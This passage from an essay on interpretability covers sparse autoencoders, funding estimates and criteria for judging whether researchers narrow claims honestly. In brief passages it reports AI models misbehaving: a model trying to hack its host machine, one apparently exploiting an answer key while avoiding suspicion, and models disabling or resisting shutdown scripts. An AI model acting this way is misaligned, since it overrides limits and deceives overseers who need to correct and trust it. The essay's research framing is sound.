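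Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disagrees about interpretability's record. He wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. In one of his examples, from 2013, two researchers developed a way to see which parts of an image a classifier responds to and used it to build the best image classifier of its time. Potts also credits interpretability with improvements to language models and to models that process images. He counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability too, which makes the field look more productive, but a funder can learn little from this about SAEs or circuits.

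These successes improved AI models, but Potts concedes that he has no success story about making AI safer. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or fix the problem.

Potts asks what he would pay for if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model. In the near term, he would rely on teams of people and AIs trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also make "a serious long-term investment in interpretability", because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate eventually. He reminds discouraged colleagues that people once dismissed neural networks and number theory too. These examples are weak support because they leave out the dismissed fields that stayed useless.

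Potts and his opponents are partly addressing different funders. Someone who pays for basic science or better models can give his examples full weight. Someone who pays for safety should give them much less, and so has to rely mainly on his expectation about the future. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came after his essay, is closer to the story he was missing, but it used a very simple method.

### The dispute in 2026

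Researchers were still using SAEs in 2026. An overview on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, describes how Anthropic investigated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. With an SAE, the researchers found active features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. When they suppressed the first two, the model became more aggressive, perhaps because it had been using those features to reason against taking the risk. This fits the narrow claim, since the SAE helped the researchers form a hypothesis but gave them no easy way to control the model.

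The same overview describes newer methods that compete with SAEs at discovery. An *activation verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. In one test, Mythos had accidentally come across an answer key, and the verbalizer's description suggested that Mythos chose a low-confidence answer because high confidence would look suspicious. But verbalizers fabricate details when uncertain and can't explain how they reached a description.

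*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 criticism of DeepMind's approach, uses that weakness against the whole pragmatic programme. Interpretability researchers need expensive tools but have to beat black-box methods that don't. Over time, only research that passes this test survives, and it may not be the research that produces understanding. The criticism cites natural language autoencoders, which are closely related to verbalizers, as failing by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be false.

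Nanda, Engels and colleagues have a partial answer, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal that others had to discover. But if understanding is useful only in much more advanced systems, no task on current models will show its full value. Someone who funds research for that reason should say so, and should not also cite successes on current tasks where simpler methods do equally well.

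Every side has an interest in the outcome. For instance, Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that understandable AI is achievable, and Goodfire's business depends on that. DeepMind's team expected people to suspect that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and denied it.

### How much money and how many people

Nobody has published a complete account of what interpretability costs. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each research agenda, in full-time equivalents, and a related page, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), does the same for the pragmatic approach. Calls for proposals give some idea of the money. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder of AI safety, invited proposals on technical safety. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability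 (2026)* was narrower, for a pilot programme on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives an older figure.

| Source | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research | 100–200 full-time equivalents on reverse-engineering, 33 listed outputs | Anything not public |
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | 30–60 full-time equivalents on pragmatic interpretability | Anything not public |
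| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | 5 people on Lindsey's team | Anthropic's other interpretability staff |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million planned over five months | The split among 21 research areas |
| Open Philanthropy, 2022 | $14,459,002 | The share for interpretability |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 to $1 million per project | The number of projects |
| Astral Codex Ten | "Tens of millions of dollars" after 2023 | The period and who paid |

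The headcounts are rough. Arb Research says it spent only about two hours on each entry and that its staff are not specialists in most of the subjects. The page on pragmatic interpretability also lists the philosopher David Chalmers and Dario Amodei, neither of whom can be working on it full time. Still, the estimates suggest that about 1.7 to 6.7 times as many people work on reverse-engineering as on the pragmatic approach. They don't settle whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded, because that also depends on how much the next researcher would add.

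Company spending is the largest gap in the grant data. If a full-time researcher costs $300,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, and the two groups don't overlap, their combined 130 to 260 people would cost $39 million to $78 million a year, excluding computing. By comparison, an equal split of Open Philanthropy's $40 million would give each research area about $1.9 million. Most of the investment may therefore be salaries that don't appear in any grant database.

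None of these figures covers SAEs alone. DeepMind's researchers were well placed to judge whether the field had over-invested in them, but outsiders can't check that judgement against a budget.

### A calculation based on Marks's 35%

A funder can estimate how far spending should fall when a claim narrows, even without a budget. For example, in an exchange with DeepMind's researchers, Sam Marks guessed that "maybe only ~35%" of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He suspected that Nanda and others attributed nearly all of the value to such discoveries.

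Marks sees most of the value in supervising a model's internal computation when nobody has data that isolates the unwanted part. For example, developers may know that a classifier relies on gender but have no labelled examples they could use to remove that reliance. Another participant doubted that this would come up much in practice, because developers could make an effort to create the data.

Suppose a funder comes to believe that only discovery remains, which leaves 35% of the original value. How much the budget should fall depends on how quickly returns diminish. Let $x$ be the budget, $v$ a measure of how valuable the research is, and $c$ the good a dollar would do in its best other use. The funder wants to maximize the value of the research minus the good the same money would do elsewhere.

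If returns grow with the logarithm of spending, every doubling of the budget adds the same amount. The funder maximises $v \ln x - cx$. At the best budget, the next dollar does as much good here as elsewhere:

$$\frac{v}{x} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{v}{c}.$$

The best budget is proportional to $v$. If $v$ falls to 35%, so does the budget, and $10 million becomes $3.5 million.

If returns grow with the square root of spending, the funder has to quadruple the budget to double the value. The funder maximises $v\sqrt{x} - cx$, which gives

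$$\frac{v}{2\sqrt{x}} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{v^2}{4c^2}.$$

The budget is now proportional to $v^2$, and $0.35^2 \approx 12\%$, so $10 million becomes about $1.2 million. The cut is larger because returns diminish more slowly, so reducing the budget raises the value of the last dollar by less, and the funder has to cut further before that dollar is worth spending. If returns grew with the 0.8th power of spending, the budget would fall to about 0.5% of its original size.

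The square-root case also shows how a true claim can fail this test. At the original best budget, the research did twice as much good as the same money would have done elsewhere. With 35% of the value left and no cut, it does only 0.7 times as much, so the funder would do better to move the whole budget than to leave it in place. Cutting to 12% of the original budget brings the ratio back to 2, so the narrow claim justifies a smaller programme but not the old one.

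These numbers are still too generous if other methods would have made some of the discoveries anyway. If they would have made half of them, only half of the 35% depends on the funder's money, and $v$ falls to 17.5%. The table gives the best budget as a share of the old one, for Marks's estimate and for someone who puts all the value in discovery:

| Discoveries that rivals would make anyway | Marks, logarithm | Marks, square root | All in discovery, logarithm | All in discovery, square root |
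|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 26% | 7% | 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 3% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 7% | 0.5% | 20% | 4% |

Someone who always valued discovery most has little reason to cut the budget just because the claim has narrowed to discovery. Their decision depends almost entirely on how the work compares with its rivals.

Which rival methods count depends on what the money is for. A funder of SAEs should compare them with verbalizers and every other way of finding surprises. For a funder of interpretability as a whole, verbalizers are part of the programme, so the only rivals are methods from outside it, and these can be strong. For example, Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks. They read the model's written reasoning, which required no access to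 its internals, and found that it was confused about conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. However, another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted.

The calculation is only illustrative. Marks's 35% was a guess about interpretability as a whole, not about SAEs, and he did not say that the other 65% had disappeared. The formulas also assume that the old budget was the best one for the old hopes. If it was only half of what those hopes justified, spending in the logarithmic case should fall to 70% of its current level, not 35%. The formulas also leave out fixed costs, and a team with 12% of its former budget may be too small to train an SAE.

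The share that rival methods would discover anyway is the easiest of these numbers to measure. A funder could give two groups the same models, time and money, but let only one group look inside the models. Such a test needs careful design. In the study with the hidden goal, some of the researchers also had a dataset containing a few obviously suspicious training documents. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

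## Reaching a verdict without accusing honest researchers

Once the broad claim, the failed test and the narrow claim are on the form, the verdict depends on five checks: when the narrow claim first appeared, how the headline text compares with the body, whether the new limit holds up, whether the broad claim returns, and whether the narrow claim is worth the money. The table matches the results to the four outcomes, with a fifth entry for cases where the record is inconclusive.

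| Verdict | Dating | Headline text | Return of the broad claim | New limit, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clarification | The narrow claim is older than the cutoff and covers the criticism | States the narrow claim plainly | Not without new evidence | Any answer |
| Open concession | The narrow claim is new, and the team says so | Any answer | Not without new evidence | Any answer |
| Silent retreat | The narrow claim is new, and the team talks as if it were old | Makes the broad claim | Not within the period fixed in advance | Any answer |
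| Motte-and-bailey retreat | Any answer | Any answer | The same people go back to it on the old evidence | Any answer |
| Not enough evidence | Nobody can fix the date | Readers can fairly take it either way | Too soon, or too few statements | Any answer |

In the week of a reply, the worst verdict that the record can support is "silent retreat so far".

When the checks conflict, whether the researchers later return to the broad claim takes priority. Suppose the team with the medical monitor had warned hospitals on page one that the monitor was only for study, then sold it to them two years later on the old evidence. The warning would be real, but it would count against the team because it shows that they knew about the limit they later ignored.

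If the broad claim does not reappear, the verdict depends first on whether the team admits having made it. A team that says "we used to claim more than this" has conceded openly, however badly its old abstract overstated the results. Without an admission, the date of the narrow claim and the paper's headline text matter more. If these conflict because the narrow claim is old but buried on page nine, a fair verdict reports both findings. The team can settle the matter by acknowledging that its abstract went too far. If it insists that the abstract never made the broad claim, it is retreating without admitting it.

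The check on the new limit helps decide whether to believe the narrow claim, and the funding check helps decide what to do next, but neither tests honesty. A foundation may stop funding an honest team because its method performed worse than a word list, or keep funding a useful method whose inventors narrowed their claim without saying so. If funders let a budget cut imply dishonesty, researchers will defend broad claims to protect their budgets. A hidden retreat can still affect a grant indirectly, because it gives the foundation a reason to trust the team's next estimate less.

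### The SAE dispute, speaker by speaker

Most of the entries for sparse autoencoders follow from the earlier checks, but the account from Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels is new. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the results of their study of 113 tasks "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before.

| Speaker | Dating | Headline text | Return of the broad claim | Verdict |
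|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind | New, and they said so | They announced the change themselves | No, they moved further away | Open concession |
| Kantamneni and Engels | New, and they said so | Their post begins with the change | None known | Open concession |
| Marks | Older than the cutoff, for his own expectations | **Contested:** a joint abstract offered "detailed understanding" | None known | Honest clarification |
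| Peng, Movva and colleagues | In the body of their 2025 preprint | **Contested:** their first title said more | None known | **Contested:** clarification for readers of the body, not enough evidence for readers of the title |
| Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic | They have not narrowed a claim | **Contested:** "highly abstract" features, or many of them | Does not apply | No retreat to judge |
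| Amodei | He has not narrowed a claim | Hopes and results side by side | Does not apply | No retreat to judge |
| Anthropic as an organisation | Cautious statements since 2024 | Cautious and bold statements | **Contested:** the sample is too small | Not enough evidence |

The verdict "no retreat to judge" is different from "not enough evidence". Templeton and colleagues may have overstated a key result, and critics can say so, but overstating a claim and retreating from it are separate faults.

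Marks and Nanda still disagree about whether the probing results refute the hopes for SAEs, but none of the verdicts depends on who is right. Nanda openly gave up a hope he had held, and Marks had put a more modest one on record, so both behaved well.

### How accusations go wrong

Critics can quote a sentence accurately and still attack a claim that nobody made. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives an example. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and something outside language. On that definition, a translation system trained on text alone would lack meaning however well it translated, even if it had built a rich internal model of the world. Other researchers then cited the argument as if it showed that language models perform badly. One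 pair used it to motivate a new training technique, even though that technique also relied on text alone.

Proof that language models translate well refutes the people who repeated Bender and Koller's argument, but not Bender and Koller's own claim. If they replied "we meant the definition", that would be an honest clarification, even though it would sound like a retreat to anyone who knew only the later citations.

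Accusers also infer motives from text, but the same narrow sentence may come from a researcher who always believed it, one who has just been persuaded, or one who is hiding a failure. It may also come from a cautious coauthor or from software the team used to revise the paper. The table avoids the question of motive by recording what people wrote and when. Other readers can check "They say they never claimed this, but it's in their abstract", while they usually can't check "They are protecting their funding".

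The most damaging mistake may be to punish people for changing their minds. Suppose an open concession costs a team 3 points of reputation, a silent retreat costs 10 if readers notice it, and readers notice one in five. The silent retreat then has an expected cost of

$$0.2 \times 10 = 2,$$

which is less than 3, so a team that cares only about reputation will keep quiet. Readers can change this by noticing more than 30% of silent retreats, which takes work, or by charging less than 2 points for a concession, which only requires them to be less scornful. The numbers are invented, but anyone who greets a concession with "so you admit that it was all hype" is raising the price of the behaviour they want.

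### Underclaiming

Readers who reward caution for its own sake make the opposite mistake. Bowman used the term *underclaiming* for statements that make systems seem much less capable than they are. Underclaiming often involves playing down other people's methods, so the term applies to critics as well as timid authors.

One of his cases began with a sound negative result. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically altered examples from a reading test in a way that fooled the best systems but not people. On one version of the altered test, the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. Newer systems did better, and by 2019 one scored 69. Yet a prominent 2020 paper still cited the result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Jia and Liang's claim was true of the models they tested, but the people citing it dropped that limit.

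Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019. Anyone reading the recent literature would have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones, and might have concluded that the successes weren't real.

Bowman worried most about credibility. The owners of a harmful system can see whether it works for them, so critics who say it doesn't, hoping to get it switched off, may lose their trust. If a hospital watches the medical monitor catch dangerous answers every week and a critic calls it useless, the hospital has less reason to listen when the same critic correctly warns that the monitor misses answers about children. Bowman also thought that people can't prepare for the effects of powerful systems if researchers keep telling them that the systems barely function.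 He said that hype remained a real problem, and thought better evaluation would reduce both hype and understatement.

### Defensive writing

Cautious wording has since become much easier to produce. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers' claims change when a language model revises their papers. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers published before ChatGPT and had eight GPT versions and four models from other developers revise each one to hold up under peer review. The models were given only the paragraph and a sentence about where it came from.

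Another model went through the results sentence by sentence and marked each *ungrounded qualification*, which restricts or questions a claim without support in the material the writer had. The main measure is how many there are per 100 words:

$$R_U = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of ungrounded qualifications}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

The marking model also recorded whether the revision kept each of the authors' claims. It counted a claim as softened if the revision weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision contradicted the original claim.

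| Writer | $R_U$, analysis of results | $R_U$, discussion | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |

When the original authors analysed results, they wrote one ungrounded qualification about every 2,500 words. GPT-6 Astra, the newest GPT version, wrote one about every 77 words.

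The models added no such qualifications when researchers asked them only to polish a paragraph, many when asked for scientific accuracy, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When three recent GPT versions reviewed a paragraph and then revised it, they retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims in a single round, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%.

Two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers, without knowing who had written the text. Both considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. Where they agreed that the authors had overstated a claim or contradicted their own results, every change was warranted. In one unnecessary change, GPT-6 Astra wrote that authorship and length "do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's own readability scores showed that summaries from one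 journal simplify more than others.

The model was usually right to withdraw a claim, but the qualifications it added were warranted less often. The two students checked 60 of these qualifications and agreed that 36 were redundant for a careful reader, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

When another model deleted only the qualifications, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. Longer deletions lowered the scores further, so some of the drop may reflect other lost content. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones and rated the authors' certainty lower, at 3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so they understood at least the basic content. Four readers are too few to generalize from, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge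 that the counts of retractions depend heavily on which model does the counting.

This weakens the dating check for recent papers. In the earlier example, finding a matching hedge raised even odds to 60%. If revision software adds hedges to nearly every paper, the chance of finding one might be 0.95 for a team that meant the narrow claim and 0.9 for a team that didn't, which gives only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.9} \approx 51\%.$$

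A hedge should count only if it names the limit in dispute. Otherwise, a paper that hedges everything would always pass the dating check.

### The "dead salmon" episode

The same checks apply to critics' claims. In early 2025, people on X and forums compared new results on SAEs with a famous brain-scanning study in which a common analysis method had found apparent activity in a dead salmon. They were suggesting that SAEs find meaning where there is none.

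The best-known of these results came from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random numbers in several ways. They then trained SAEs on both the real and the random models and scored the features' automatic descriptions in the usual way. In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. A random model has learned nothing, so a high average score can't by itself show that an SAE has found something a model learned.

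Part of the explanation may be that text has a sparse structure of its own. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a long list of features of the text, mostly zero, and let a matrix $D$ squeeze them into a shorter list of activations with a little noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$:

$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

If a random layer multiplies these activations by a matrix $W$, the result is

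$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ is still there, only mixed differently. An SAE could therefore recover features of the text from a layer that does nothing useful. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network could make its inputs look sparser. They left open which explanation matters more in full-size models.

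Filling in the form shows that the broad claim, that SAEs learn nothing meaningful, came mostly from commenters on the paper. In their limitations section, Heap and colleagues write that "we do not claim that SAEs fail to capture information from trained Transformers". They also observed that trained models had more complex and abstract features, especially in later layers, which the average scores often missed.

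SAE researchers replied that random-weight controls had been done before. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a version of their small one-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and Bricken's team couldn't make much sense of the others. Commenters pointed out that single-token features are the easiest for a language model to describe and predict, which would explain the high scores.

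The reply is accurate, and it corrects anyone who thought the field had never run the control. But it supports Heap and colleagues' point. If a feature for the word "file" can score as well as a feature for an abstract idea, the average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found abstract ideas. Bricken and colleagues had judged one small model by eye, whereas the newer study covered many layers and model sizes with the scores researchers were actually using.

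The critics also changed their paper's title. The first version was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which is a claim about SAEs. Heap and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026 under a new title, which is about the scores. The change narrows the claim fairly, and in the most visible place possible. But the disclaimer in the later version isn't evidence of what readers of the first one knew, just as Anthropic's added abstract is no answer to a complaint from 2024. People who had spread the salmon comparison would need to correct it themselves.

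A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported a harsher test, which used artificial data with known features so that researchers could count how many an SAE found. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while reconstructing about 71% of the variation in the data. This result bears directly on whether SAEs find the right features, although artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter. It can't justify what people said in early 2025, because they didn't have it yet. By the same rule, a team that made an unsupported claim gets no credit for honesty if the claim later turns out to be true.

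### How to narrow a claim openly

An open concession needs four parts: the old claim in its original words, the evidence that changed your mind, a correction to the abstract and any other headline text, and a result that would refute the new claim. The team with the medical monitor could publish this:

> In our abstract, we wrote that our monitor detects harmful medical advice in language models. We no longer think it does this well enough to protect patients. It flagged 60 of 100 harmful answers, while searching for a list of alarming words flagged 75. We have corrected the abstract and told the foundation that funded us. We now claim only that the monitor helps researchers find drugs that a model confuses with each other. If researchers who use it find no more planted confusions than researchers who only question the model, we will withdraw this claim too.

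The notice takes less than a page and reaches the foundation as well as the critics. Anyone who later quotes the old abstract can find out that it no longer stands.

Kantamneni and Engels did most of this in their post. They linked to the earlier post they were correcting and described a pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared whenever they found a stronger baseline. They wrote, "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

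One of their mistakes is easy to repeat. SAE probes had seemed to help on very noisy data because the researchers had taken the best test score among all the methods. If the best baseline scores $a$ and the SAE probe scores $b$, this procedure reports $\max(a, b)$, which is never lower than $a$, so adding a useless method can improve the result by luck but can't worsen it. When they chose the method on separate validation data, as a real user would have to, they couldn't reliably identify the best one and the advantage disappeared.

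They were also specific about what they still believed. They still found SAEs convenient for spotting faults in datasets, and suggested that SAEs might do better than other methods on a benchmark that required a lot of interpretability work in little time, which is a test SAEs could fail. They thought someone would have to find more successful applications to justify more work on SAEs in their current form, but they still considered research on a better future version reasonable.

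Open concessions attract criticism like any other claim. A commenter objected that the experiments had used the same layer of the model for every task. If a concept is clear only at another layer, an SAE probe limited to a few features does badly, while a dense probe can combine many weak clues. Someone replied that this was a fair point in principle but probably made little difference. The exchange was about how much the correction would change the results, and nobody had to accuse anyone of bad faith.

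A narrow claim can be candid and still wrong, as an experiment with AI research agents illustrates. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents began with marketable claims and "diligently retired them in favor of negative results". The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

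The original authors rejected both papers. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model that reads tables is given unfamiliar data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, saw them fail, and concluded that no usable signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the question himself, called this "a huge leap". The negative claim was as much an overstatement as a more marketable claim of success would have been. The reviewer of the other agent's paper called it "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done".

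AI reviewers had identified many of the same faults while the agents were still working. The agents responded to basic objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could call the paper honest. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the pattern is a useful warning for human researchers. A weak test that comes out badly is a reason to run a better one, and conceding the broad claim too early can hide that nobody has properly tested it.

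Conferences could make open narrowing routine by asking for a list of claims before publication. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose this for papers that call a highly capable model safe enough in some respect, for example because its developers have reduced a danger sufficiently. Authors would list each such claim with its scope, its uncertainty and the material someone would need to check it. What a claim may support would then depend on who can check it:

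| Who can check the evidence | What the claim may support |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Nobody outside the company | Background only, and never the conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" a claim. A company that can't show its evidence even in confidence may still describe its experience, but can't use that experience to justify a release. One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim when a company refuses even confidential checks.

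The proposal has a gap that could allow motte-and-bailey arguments. Tests of abilities such as cyberattack and self-replication count whatever the authors conclude, but any other claim counts only if the authors argue in the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications that a model is safe enough or ready for release. A company could therefore report bare numbers in the paper and leave "safe enough" to its press release. Most papers on SAEs would fall outside the rule because their authors don't claim that any model is safe. Those authors could still attach such a list voluntarily, which would give later readers a dated record of what the team claimed. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that this would take several hours.
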